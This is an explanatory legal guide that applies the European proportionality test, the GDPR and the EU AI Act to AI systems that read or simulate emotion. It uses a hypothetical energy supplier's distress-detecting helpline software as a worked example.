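# Applying the Legal Proportionality Test to AI That Reads or Simulates Emotion

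## What the proportionality test is and whom it binds

European courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a limit on a fundamental right is lawful. A government may restrict rights such as privacy, but it has to justify the restriction, and judges check the justification in stages. They ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the gain is worth the intrusion.

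Emotion recognition and simulated rapport, two abilities of current AI systems, create much the same conflict between a useful aim and a person's private life. Emotion recognition is the use of a machine to infer a person's emotions or intentions. For example, an energy supplier might run software on its helpline that checks callers' voices for signs of distress, so that staff can offer a struggling customer more time to pay. Simulated rapport is system behaviour that gives a user the impression of being liked, understood or in a relationship. An everyday example is a companion chatbot that opens a conversation with "I missed you this weekend".

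The same emotion-reading voice software could serve a crisis line or a debt collector, and the same warm chatbot could serve a lonely pensioner or a business that wants to keep customers from cancelling subscriptions. Allowing or banning all emotion reading or simulation would therefore settle very little. It is harder to say whether one structured test could be used to decide which deployments may include these abilities. The proportionality test is the natural candidate because European judges have used it on similar conflicts for half a century.

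### The four stages

*Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) describes a procedure that starts once someone has shown that a government measure infringes a right. Judges first confirm that the measure has a legitimate aim, one that the constitution lets the government pursue. They then test for suitability, which requires the means to be rationally connected to the aim. Next they test for necessity, which the measure fails if a less restrictive alternative would achieve the same aim. If the measure passes all these tests, judges move to balancing, where they weigh its benefits against the harm to the right.

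For the energy supplier, the aim would be to help customers who cannot pay. Suitability depends on whether the software identifies distressed callers, which has to be shown with evidence. Necessity depends on whether staff could ask callers instead, or callers could press a key. The balancing step is to decide whether the help some callers get justifies having a machine analyse every caller's voice.

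The order of the stages matters because a measure that does nothing for its aim has no benefit to weigh, so judges can reject it without deciding what privacy is worth. Balancing is the most contestable stage, and the German legal theorist Robert Alexy proposed a weight formula to structure it.

Stone Sweet and Mathews do not expect the procedure to produce answers by itself. They report that some critics fear judges will defer to governments and "balance rights away", while others think the test makes judges the masters of policy. Both worries apply to AI. A lenient assessor can pass almost any system by describing its benefit generously, and a strict one can use the necessity stage to redesign the company's product.

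### From police law to Article 52(1)

The test began as a restraint on the police in the late nineteenth century, when the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court started asking whether police measures went further than their purpose required. Its Kreuzberg judgment of 1882 is the usual landmark. The jurist Fritz Fleiner later supplied the proverb that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons. When a measure did nothing for public safety, the Prussian judges also took that as a sign that the police had another aim. The same inference would apply to a company whose distress-detection software detects distress poorly but accurately identifies customers who are about to leave.

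After the Second World War, the German Federal Constitutional Court brought the test into constitutional law. In 1958 it struck down a Bavarian rule that rationed pharmacy licences by population, because the state had less restrictive ways to protect public health.

European Community law, the forerunner of today's EU law, took up proportionality in *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft mbH v Einfuhr- und Vorratsstelle für Getreide und Futtermittel* (1970), a dispute about maize meal before the Court of Justice, the Community's highest court. A Frankfurt trading firm had a licence to export 20,000 tonnes and had lodged a deposit as security. It exported about 11,487 tonnes, and the authorities kept some 17,000 marks. A German administrative court thought the scheme disproportionate under the German constitution. The Court of Justice refused to measure Community law against a national constitution,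 but it looked for an equivalent guarantee within Community law and then considered the complaint on its merits.

The firm had proposed a milder scheme in which traders would declare what they had exported and which licences they had not used. The judges replied that such declarations would cover only the past, whereas officials needed reliable forecasts. Fines after the event would not work either, since some traders would be in other countries and hard to reach. The judges therefore found the deposit "both necessary and appropriate", and its cost modest beside the value of the goods. The same reasoning still applies at the necessity stage, where a milder alternative defeats a measure only if it also achieves the aim.

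By 1990 the Court of Justice had a settled formula for proportionality. It applied the formula to a ban on five hormones in livestock farming in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food*, known as *Fedesa* after the industry federation that brought the case. A ban must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate objective, the legislature must choose the least burdensome measure that would work, and the drawbacks must be proportionate to the aim.

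In *Fedesa*, the industry challenged the ban at every stage of the proportionality test. The applicants argued that the ban was unenforceable and would feed a black market, that information and advice would reassure consumers just as well, and that traders would lose too much money. All three arguments failed, largely because the judges applied each stage leniently. The treaty gave the legislature political responsibility for farm policy, so the judges would overturn its choice only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". They addressed the traders' losses in a single sentence, holding that the ban's aims were important enough to justify even substantial losses.

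The EU later wrote the test into its bill of rights, the *Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012), which has bound its institutions since 2009. Article 52(1) makes limits on rights "subject to the principle of proportionality" and allows them "only if they are necessary" and either serve a general interest that the EU recognises or protect other people's rights.

### "Necessary in a democratic society"

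The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies a related test. It enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 states that is separate from the EU. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Its second paragraph, reproduced in the Court's *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), allows a public authority to interfere only in accordance with the law and only where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose on a fixed list. The list includes public safety, health and other people's rights, and the Charter has no equivalent.

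Stone Sweet and Mathews trace the Strasbourg court's reading of "necessary" to *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), a case about the censorship of a book. The judges treated the word as weaker than "indispensable" but stronger than "useful" or "reasonable", and tied it to a "pressing social need". National authorities assess that need first, with some leeway called the "margin of appreciation", and the court supervises how they use it. In *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), the judges applied a necessity test to the right to privacy and condemned laws that criminalised homosexual acts.

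The Strasbourg judges later required national courts to apply the test too. *Peck v. the United Kingdom* (2003) arose from the broadcast of closed-circuit camera footage. British courts at the time would overturn an official decision only if it was irrational, and the Strasbourg judges held that this check was too weak to give Peck an effective remedy.

The European Court of Human Rights allows states a narrower margin of appreciation where an important part of someone's existence or identity is at stake, and a wider one where states disagree on a sensitive moral question. The Court of Justice is stricter on personal data, according to *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data and advises on new laws. The Court of Justice accepts limits on data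 protection only so far as they are strictly necessary, in commerce as much as in policing, while the Strasbourg court reserves strict necessity for particular contexts, such as secret surveillance. Where the Charter and the Convention protect the same right, EU law may protect it more than the Convention does, but not less, so an assessor in the EU can treat the Convention as a minimum.

### What judges check before the stages begin

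Article 52(1) also contains conditions that come before necessity and balancing. The EDPS (2019) guidelines on proportionality put them in a fixed order, and a measure that fails either of the first two is unlawful without further analysis.

The limit must be "provided for by law", which means that people must be able to find the law and foresee how it will apply to them. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which involved facial recognition, the European Court of Human Rights strongly doubted that Russian law met this standard, because its wording seemed to allow biometric data to be processed in connection with any type of court proceedings.

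Next, the limit must respect the essence of the right, the core that no aim, however important, can justify destroying. According to the EDPS, a limit fails this requirement when it empties the right of its basic content and the person can no longer exercise it. The EDPS admits that there is little case law on this, but two judgments of the Court of Justice help show where the line falls. *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) concerned a law that made companies store data about everyone's communications, such as who contacted whom, but not the content. The Court held that the law left the essence of privacy intact, but struck it down later in the analysis because it went beyond what was strictly necessary. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court held that legislation giving public authorities general access to the content of communications did compromise the essence.

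A machine's reading of emotion is hard to place on that scale. Voice analysis works on the sound of the conversation itself, so it intrudes more deeply than a record of who called whom, but its use on one supplier's helpline is far narrower than general state access to everybody's calls. Neither case would support an assessor who declared the essence violated and so skipped the remaining stages.

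Finally, the measure must pursue an objective of general interest or protect other people's rights. The EDPS asks legislators to describe the objective in enough detail to judge whether the measure is necessary. "Improving customer care" would be too vague for the helpline, since almost any product could fit that description.

### One word with several meanings

The sources use "proportionality" to mean different things. In *Digital Rights Ireland* the Court of Justice described the principle as consisting of appropriateness and necessity, and did not mention weighing. In 2017 the EDPS used "proportionality test" to mean the weighing at the end. It treated effectiveness as part of necessity, so that a measure counts as necessary only if it is both effective and the least intrusive option. Its 2019 guidelines are internally inconsistent. One passage explains "appropriateness" as proportionality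 in the narrow sense, while a footnote beside it lists the two as separate steps.

Effectiveness comes up in two of the eight steps in the EDPS's one-page quick guide. Step four, under necessity, is to choose an option that is effective and least intrusive. Step five, under proportionality, is to assess the importance of the objective and whether the measure meets it. The repetition is defensible because an assessor needs to know whether a measure works at all before comparing it with alternatives, and how well it works before weighing its benefit.

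More recently the EDPS has moved back towards the German order. Under its *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025), lawmakers ask first whether a measure is appropriate, then whether it is necessary, and then whether it is proportionate "in the strict sense". The EDPS remarks that the appropriateness test is very often not difficult to pass, which is probably true for legislation. A company that buys emotion recognition software can be less confident of passing, because it may not know whether the product works. This is a good reason to keep suitability as a separate stage. It is least confusing to give each stage its own name and use "proportionality test" only for the whole sequence.

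### Whom the test binds

Judges developed the proportionality test to control the state. Article 8(2) of the Convention covers interference "by a public authority". The Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states only when they implement EU law, as legalblog.ie's *Scope of Charter* explains. The EDPS wrote its toolkit and guidelines for people who draft or scrutinise legislation. Energy suppliers and makers of companion chatbots are none of these, but the test still applies to them indirectly in two ways.

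Data protection law is the more direct of the two. Article 8 of the Charter, the right to the protection of personal data, sets standards that the EDPS reads as binding on "the State or any other actor". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turns those standards into duties for anyone who handles personal data, and several of these duties match stages of the test. A company must set a specific and legitimate purpose, which corresponds to the aim. Under data minimisation, it may use only the data that the purpose requires, which is a necessity test. If it relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal ground for processing, it must show that the processing is necessary for those interests and that the rights of the people concerned do not override them, which adds balancing. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment that covers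 necessity and proportionality, for processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

The other way the test reaches private parties is through the state's own duties. Under the Convention, states must both refrain from intruding on people's private lives and protect them from intrusion by others. The European Court of Human Rights applies similar principles to both duties, centred on a fair balance between competing interests. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private employer had monitored a worker's electronic messages and dismissed him. The Court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect him, and it listed questions that national courts should ask in such cases, including whether the employer could have used less intrusive methods. The case was against Romania, not the employer. States also have some choice in how they protect private life, and ordinary civil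 remedies may be enough for less serious intrusions between individuals.

Most AI that reads or simulates emotion comes from companies, and the test works differently for them than for public bodies, starting with the aim. A legislature must point to a general interest or the rights of others, whereas a company may rely on its own commercial interest, and the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. A company can therefore put forward reducing unpaid bills as the aim of distress detection, which a ministry could not do.

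The company that wants to deploy the software is also the first to judge whether it is proportionate, without the public debate that a bill would get. The judges in *Fedesa* deferred to the legislature because it carried political responsibility for its choice. No company can claim that deference, yet in practice its own assessment stands until a regulator, a court or a complaining customer challenges it.

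The last difference is that data protection law covers reading emotion much more fully than simulating it. The helpline cannot work without analysing callers' voices, so data protection law, and with it most of the test, applies as soon as the software is switched on. A chatbot, however, can tell every user that it missed them without inferring anything about any of them. It will usually store their conversations, and the GDPR governs that storage, but a lonely user feels loved because of what the chatbot says.

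## Describing the deployment, its aim and the rights it touches

An assessor cannot apply the proportionality test to something described only as "an empathetic assistant". The phrase could mean a chatbot that apologises, a phone system that detects sobbing, or a database of customers who have sounded upset. The EDPS quick guide therefore starts with a factual description of the measure, before any question about rights or necessity.

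The energy supplier's helpline takes 10,000 calls a day, and the caller is in distress in about 500 of them (5%). The software analyses the voice on every call and alerts staff when it detects distress, so that they can transfer the caller to an adviser trained in payment problems. For every distressed caller, it analyses about 19 who are not in distress. It also records the voices of the staff.

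### What to record about each feature

The assessor needs to know which signal the software captures, what state it infers, what the company does with the inference and what it stores. The assessor should also record who is exposed and who gains. Vendors often bundle several features, and the answers can differ for each feature. For example, the supplier may want only the distress alert, but the package also includes a coaching score for staff and a warning that a customer may cancel.

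| | Distress alert | Staff coaching score | Cancellation warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Caller's voice | Staff member's voice | Caller's voice and words |
| State inferred | Distress | Irritation | Intention to leave |
| Use | Transfer to a trained adviser | Feedback from a manager | Discount offer |
| Storage | With the call recording | In the personnel file | In the customer's account |
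| People exposed | All callers and anyone audible near them | All helpline staff | All callers and anyone audible near them |
| Who gains | Distressed callers, and the supplier through fewer unpaid bills | The supplier | The supplier, and customers who get a discount |

Product names are a poor guide to these answers. As CX Today explains in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*, software sold as "sentiment analysis" may sort a customer's words into positive and negative, or it may infer stress and vulnerability from the sound of the voice. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, which includes data about the face or voice. Software that works only from a transcript therefore falls outside the definition.

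Under the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, software does emotion recognition if it concludes that a speaker is angry, but not if it only registers a raised voice. Inferring emotion from the way someone types also counts, but inferring it from the content of a written text does not. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions. Vendors cannot avoid the definition by relabelling emotions, because detecting "an angry attitude" from a voice still counts. In *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, the Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves the final decision to the Court of Justice.

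The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, doubts these distinctions will work in practice. In *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it argues that pain and tiredness produce expressions that look like emotion, and that neither the Act nor the guidance separates mood from emotion. It also finds the law unclear on software that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber. The supplier should therefore record everything the package can infer, including through features it plans to leave switched off.

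Staff need their own entry. The AI Act bans most emotion recognition in the workplace, and in the Commission's examples the ban covers a call centre that tracks its employees' anger but not one that tracks its customers' anger. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that one system may pick up both groups at once, and that the Commission deals with this only briefly. The supplier has to find out whether its phone system keeps the two sides of a call on separate channels. If it does not, the distress alert will analyse staff too, whatever the supplier intends.

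Storage can affect how intrusive the system is more than the analysis does. The EDPS asks whether a measure would allow precise conclusions about people's private lives. A score deleted when the call ends reveals little, but two years of scores in a customer's account could reveal when a household ran out of money or someone in it fell ill.

### An aim that can fail

The supplier must also state its aim precisely enough that someone could later check whether it was met. In its proportionality guidelines, the EDPS asks for this precision when assessing both necessity and balancing. It uses a checklist from the Commission's method for assessing new laws, under which objectives must be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and tied to a date.

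The guidelines include an example of an aim that was too broad. In December 2017 the Commission proposed connecting the EU's large databases on borders, migration and security, partly for "combating irregular migration and ensuring a high level of security". The EDPS accepted that these purposes were legitimate but found them too vague to limit anything. It recommended defining irregular migration by the entry conditions in existing law and security by a list of crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

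Regulators expect similar precision from companies. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection regulators, issued an opinion on how companies should state their purposes. According to Hogan Lovells' *Article 29 Working Party gives new guidance*, the opinion listed "improving user experience" among the purposes that are usually too vague without more detail.

"Improve customer experience" has the same defect. "Find callers in distress and route them to a trained adviser" is better because the supplier can check it. Trained listeners could review a sample of calls and count how many distressed callers reached an adviser. The supplier would also need a target, a date and a baseline. The EDPS wants an evaluation of existing measures before anyone proposes a new one. Helpline staff presumably notice some of the 500 distressed callers already, so the software's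 benefit is only the additional callers it helps to reach an adviser.

A vague aim makes every stage of the proportionality test easy to pass:

- **Suitability:** almost any change improves someone's experience in some way, so the software cannot fail. If it misses most distressed callers but shortens the queue, the supplier can still report success.
- **Necessity:** letting callers press a key for help might find as many people in distress, but the supplier could reply that it does nothing for the "experience" of everyone else and so is no substitute.
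- **Balancing:** the supplier can count all 10,000 callers as beneficiaries instead of the 500 whom the software is meant to help.

Judge Koskelo of the European Court of Human Rights warned in *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019) that data protection principles become diluted, "possibly to the extent of practical irrelevance", when the purpose of the processing has no meaningful definition. The EDPS quotes this passage.

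An aim can also be too narrow. If the supplier wrote "detect distress in every caller's voice", only voice analysis could achieve it, so there would be no alternatives to compare at the necessity stage. The aim should describe a result for people and leave the method open.

When a supplier bundles several aims together, a sympathetic aim can end up justifying features that serve the others. Suppose the supplier wants the package "to support distressed callers, coach staff and retain customers". A key-press option would serve only the first aim and better training only the second, so neither could match the whole package. The remedy is to give each feature its own aim and run the stages separately for each. Keeping customers is a legitimate commercial aim, but the cancellation warning has to pass the test without counting the benefits of the distress alert.

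The supplier wants to help customers who cannot pay, but even the improved aim assumes that distress is a reliable sign of this. The supplier should write that assumption down, because some calm, polite callers have no money left and some callers in tears have just lost a relative.

### Which rights the helpline touches

The most obvious rights at stake are private life and data protection, which are separate rights in the Charter. The right to private life, under Article 7, protects control over who learns what we feel. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga argue in *EU law and emotion data* (2023) that people build trust by choosing to whom they reveal their emotions, and that a machine that infers emotions takes away some of that choice. Pereira and Rodrigues add in *The Hidden Costs of Feeling Seen* (2025) that tone of voice is often unconscious, so callers may give away feelings they meant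 to hide. They think the intrusion exists even when nobody identifies the person or keeps the data. They also warn about bystanders, who for the helpline might be a partner or child talking in the background.

The right to data protection under Article 8 applies only when someone can link the information to a person. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga describe a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London that chose its advertisements by the apparent age, gender and mood of passers-by, without identifying them. They argue that the GDPR may not apply to such a system. It does apply to the helpline, because the supplier knows whose account each call concerns. EU lawmakers are revising the GDPR, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position in October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the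 Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data.

According to Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, the GDPR obliges a company to disclose the purpose and category of the data it infers, but not the particular emotion. A caller might be told that the supplier "analyses emotional data" and never learn that the software had marked her as distressed, unless she used her separate right to request her data. If she disagreed with the label, it is hard to see what evidence she could offer against it.

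The right to non-discrimination under Article 21 is relevant because emotion recognition may work less well for some groups. Pereira and Rodrigues explain that these systems often rely on intonation, pitch and rhythm, which vary with dialect and culture, so a model trained on one group can misread another. On the helpline, callers with an unfamiliar accent might miss a transfer and extra time to pay. Pereira and Rodrigues also say that systems often misclassify the emotions of autistic people, but the study they cite examined how well autistic adults recognise other people's emotions, so it only weakly supports this claim.

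Whether the deployment affects mental integrity, which Article 3 protects, depends mainly on what the supplier does with the inference. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga worry most about manipulation, and imagine a seller that charges more for a plane ticket when a customer sounds anxious. The distress alert as described does not exploit callers' emotions in this way, but the cancellation warning could if the supplier learned that worried callers accept smaller discounts.

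Freedom of thought, under Article 10, is harder to apply. The Commission's guidelines list it with privacy and dignity among the rights that emotion recognition can affect, but they do not explain how. Lawyers generally treat the freedom to hold a thought, as distinct from expressing it, as absolute, and the EDPS notes that absolute rights cannot be balanced against other interests. If software really did read thoughts, no balancing would be possible. Distress detection does much less than that, since the software only guesses at a feeling from sounds the caller has made. The argument is stronger against systems that infer intentions, as the cancellation warning does.

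Dignity, under Article 1, is the vaguest of these rights, so an assessor should tie it to a particular way of treating people. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga base their concern on the role that emotions play in a person's sense of self. For the helpline, the clearest example would be staff transferring a caller because of her score after she has said she is fine and does not want a transfer. A rule that the caller's answer always overrides the score would remove most of that problem.

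### When emotion data gets special protection

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Sensitive data includes health data, data revealing ethnic origin or political opinions, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A company's legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. The classification therefore determines whether the supplier can justify the software by weighing its interests against the callers' rights, or would probably need every caller's explicit consent.

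Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga argue that emotion data is never special data as such, because the GDPR's closed list of special categories does not mention emotions. On their view, protection depends on the data that goes into the system. Heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance are health data, since the GDPR's definition covers a person's physiological state. Analysis of faces, voices and text usually falls outside Article 9. Voice data would count as biometric only if the company used it to identify the speaker, and software that tells staff to show more empathy to an angry caller does not do that. Strangely, the same finding of distress would be based on specially protected data if it came from a wristband, but not if it came from a phone call. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga consider this a gap in the law and want specific protection for emotion data.

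The AI Act adds to the confusion because its definition of biometric data does not require identification. A voice recording can therefore be biometric under the AI Act and ordinary personal data under the GDPR. The Commission says each definition applies in its own field. The Future of Privacy Forum replies that, under the AI Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR, which could leave many emotion recognition systems outside the ban in workplaces and education.

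The main argument for applying Article 9 to voices is that they may reveal health conditions. datenschutz notizen's *Voice data as a health indicator* describes research in which changes in the tone or speed of speech may point to depression, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The Court of Justice has also read Article 9 broadly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, a Lithuanian case from 2022, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could fall under Article 9, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. By the same logic, a recording from which someone could deduce depression might be health data.

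The disagreement is over whether Article 9 covers everything that data could reveal or only what a company tries to learn from it. Taken literally, the first reading goes too far, because an accent hints at ethnic origin, so every recorded phone call would become special category data. Regulators have not gone that far. In a 2022 ruling, the Hungarian data protection authority treated the results of Budapest Bank's voice analysis as high-risk but ordinary personal data.

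For the helpline, the Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga reading fits better as long as the software flags only distress during a call, because worry about a bill is not a diagnosis. This changes if the supplier trains the software to detect depression, or stores a label such as "mentally vulnerable" in the customer's account. Trained advisers will also hear about illness from callers, so their notes will contain health data even if the software's score does not.

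## Checking what the law has already banned or allowed

Before the energy supplier pays anyone to test its distress software, it should find out whether lawmakers have already decided if the software may be used. If a statute bans a use, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, not the provider that develops it) has no proportionality test to run. It cannot argue for an exception because its product is unusually accurate or its aim unusually kind. If the statute only attaches duties to the use, the deployer still has to work through the stages of the test.

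The AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in education and treats nearly all other uses as high-risk. It also requires deployers to tell people when such a system is analysing them.

### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, as Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) points out, so it came out of the later negotiations.

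Lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 44 of the Act's preamble. They had serious scientific concerns about whether machines can infer emotions, because people express feelings differently across cultures and situations, and even one person is not consistent. They listed limited reliability, a lack of specificity (a frown may mean anger or concentration) and limited generalisability, meaning a system may fail on people unlike those it learned from. Such systems could therefore discriminate, and they intrude on people's rights. Lawmakers also cited the imbalance of power at work and in education, where a wrong or unwelcome reading could lead to worse treatment of a person or a whole group.

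This is a proportionality judgement that lawmakers made once, in advance, for every employer and school. Doubts about reliability concern suitability, because a tool that misreads people does little to achieve any aim. The worry about power belongs to balancing, because an intrusion is more serious when the person watching controls your wages or grades. The exceptions also belong to balancing, because they cover the aims that lawmakers thought important enough to outweigh the intrusion. The recital does not discuss milder alternatives, so it does not visibly apply the necessity test.

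The scientific doubts cannot explain where lawmakers drew the line, however. A customer's face is no easier to read than an employee's, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the same doubts about emotion recognition in general. The banned uses differ from those that are only regulated in the imbalance of power involved. An assessor should therefore not treat the absence of a ban on reading customers' emotions as a finding that the technology works on them. A customer in arrears who depends on the supplier for heating is also in a weak position, but lawmakers left the deployer to weigh that imbalance.

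An employer who thinks the ban is wrong could only challenge the ban itself, perhaps as an excessive limit on the freedom to conduct a business. That challenge would very probably fail if judges gave lawmakers as much latitude as they did in *Fedesa*, the hormones case.

An employer who relies on the safety or medical exception must still apply the necessity part of the proportionality test, but only to the aims that lawmakers selected. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), "safety" covers life and health but not property, so an employer cannot use the exception to catch thieves. "Medical" does not cover general monitoring of stress, and a system that looks for burnout or depression among staff remains unlawful. Even a use that qualifies must be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on how long it runs and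 how many people it covers. The employer must also check whether something less intrusive would serve the same purpose, and its own business needs do not count.

HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the Commission also applies the ban to recruitment and probation.

### High-risk status is not permission

Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban is high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and show that it performs accurately. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27.

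High-risk classification does not prohibit a use, but it does not make the use lawful either. The European Commission takes this position in its draft guidelines, where it notes that the Charter, data protection law and consumer law all still apply, although vendors have a commercial reason to present the classification as a licence with conditions. The wording of the list supports the Commission, since point 1 of *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers biometric systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law. A vendor could therefore meet every requirement of the Act and still break the GDPR because it had no legal ground for analysing callers' voices. The Hungarian regulator's ruling on Budapest Bank's voice analysis was a data protection ruling, and a high-risk label would not have protected the bank.

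Lawmakers regulated these systems as products. They asked whether the software is well made and well supervised, but mostly left open whether a particular helpline should use it. The deployer uses the proportionality test to answer that question.

A vendor may also argue that its product is not high-risk at all. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The distress alert would probably fail to qualify, for reasons in the European Commission's draft:

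- A system that produces a specific evaluation of a case does more than prepare for a decision.
- Adding a human who makes the final decision does not by itself change the classification.
- The exemption is never available for profiling, which means automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's health, economic situation or behaviour.

The alert evaluates how an identified customer is coping, which looks like profiling. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, so the Commission encourages buyers to check the EU database where providers must register their exemption claims.

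The supplier should also be careful about building the tool itself. If it set up a general-purpose voice model to flag distress, the supplier would become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties.

### Which rules apply now

Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The duties for systems on the Annex III list now start on 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It is separate from the pending revision of the GDPR.

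European Parliament Research's *AI Act* explains that one reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The amending regulation did not relax the workplace ban, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists, along with a new ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images.

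A supplier that buys distress software in December 2026 will therefore have no right under the high-risk rules to accuracy documentation from the vendor. It has to ask for the evidence in the contract or run its own tests. The GDPR already applies in full, including the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment, so the delay does not postpone the proportionality test.

The start date of the duty to inform people did not change, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50(3), a deployer must tell the people exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating, at the latest when they are first exposed to it. The duty does not cover systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime. AKOS's *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, guidance from the Slovenian communications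 regulator, assigns the duty to deployers, not providers.

On the helpline, a recorded message at the start of the call could satisfy the duty towards the caller, but bystanders who start talking in the background later would not hear it. The notice also only has to disclose that the system is running, so, as with the GDPR's disclosure duty, the caller would not learn from it that the software had marked her as distressed.

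The assessor should date this part of the work because these rules keep changing. The Commission must regularly review the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and it published its first review on 22 May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Boundary cases

The European Commission's guidelines on banned practices and on high-risk systems cover many borderline uses. The Commission published the high-risk guidelines as drafts on 19 May 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026) and consulted on them until 23 July (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). No final version had appeared by early December. The table combines some of the high-risk examples with examples from the guidelines on banned practices. The official copy of the high-risk examples is on the Commission's *Biometrics* page.

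| Use | What the software infers | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre analyses customers' voices to route angry callers to a human | Customers' emotions | High-risk |
| A call centre analyses its staff by voice or webcam | Staff members' emotions | Banned, with an allowance for personal training |
| A smartwatch tracks its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate | The wearer's emotions | High-risk |
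| A games company films players' faces and posture to improve a game | Excitement, anger, frustration | High-risk |
| A car's cameras watch for a drowsy driver | Fatigue, a physical state | Not emotion recognition |
| Software infers mood from the way someone types | Emotions | High-risk, and banned at work |
| Software infers tone from what someone has typed | Tone or sentiment | Not emotion recognition |
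| A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile | Nothing beyond the smile | Not emotion recognition |

In the Commission's examples of the driver and the games player, both systems track the same signals (body posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze) but infer different things from them. The same equipment can therefore have a different legal status depending on what the system infers, and a software update could turn a fatigue monitor into an emotion recognition system.

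The smartwatch is a surprising inclusion, because the wearer chose the device and may be the only person who sees the results. The European Commission considers that irrelevant and calls the inference itself intrusive. This strict position makes high-risk classification a poor measure of how bad an intrusion is, because it puts a mood tracker that reports only to its owner in the same category as cameras that screen a concert crowd for aggression. The two can be distinguished only at the balancing stage.

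The Act's distinction between text and biometric data creates the opposite problem. Its definition of emotion recognition excludes transcripts, so a supplier that searched them for signs of distress would avoid the ban, the high-risk duties for emotion recognition systems and the Article 50 notice. Yet a transcript in which a caller explains that she has stopped heating her children's bedroom reveals more than the tremor in her voice. The Act's rules depend on the type of signal rather than on how deeply its use intrudes. The GDPR and the stages of the proportionality test still apply to the transcript.

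The same distinction applies to companion chatbots. The European Commission notes in its draft that the Act does not specifically classify language-based AI companions as high-risk, but that a companion could become high-risk if it inferred emotions from a user's voice or video.

### The helpline's callers and its staff

The distress alert is close to the Commission's example of a call centre that monitors callers for anger to decide when to bring in a human. Analysing callers is therefore high-risk but not banned, so it can still be assessed. The vendor could not plausibly present distress as a physical state like pain, because the Commission reads "emotions" broadly and the alert is meant to find people who are upset.

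The cancellation warning can also be assessed. Because the definition covers intentions as well as emotions, a system that uses a caller's voice to predict that she will cancel is high-risk even if it never labels an emotion. The vendor could not avoid this classification by moving the word analysis into a separate module, because the Commission treats components that work together towards a high-risk purpose as a single system.

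The staff coaching score is banned because it infers irritation from employees' voices, and evidence of better customer service would not make it lawful. The Commission does allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, as long as HR staff do not receive the results and they have no effect on assessment, promotion or the working relationship. A supplier would be unwise to rely on this, because the text of Article 5(1)(f) contains exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, and a court could decide that the Commission's exception for training has no basis in it.

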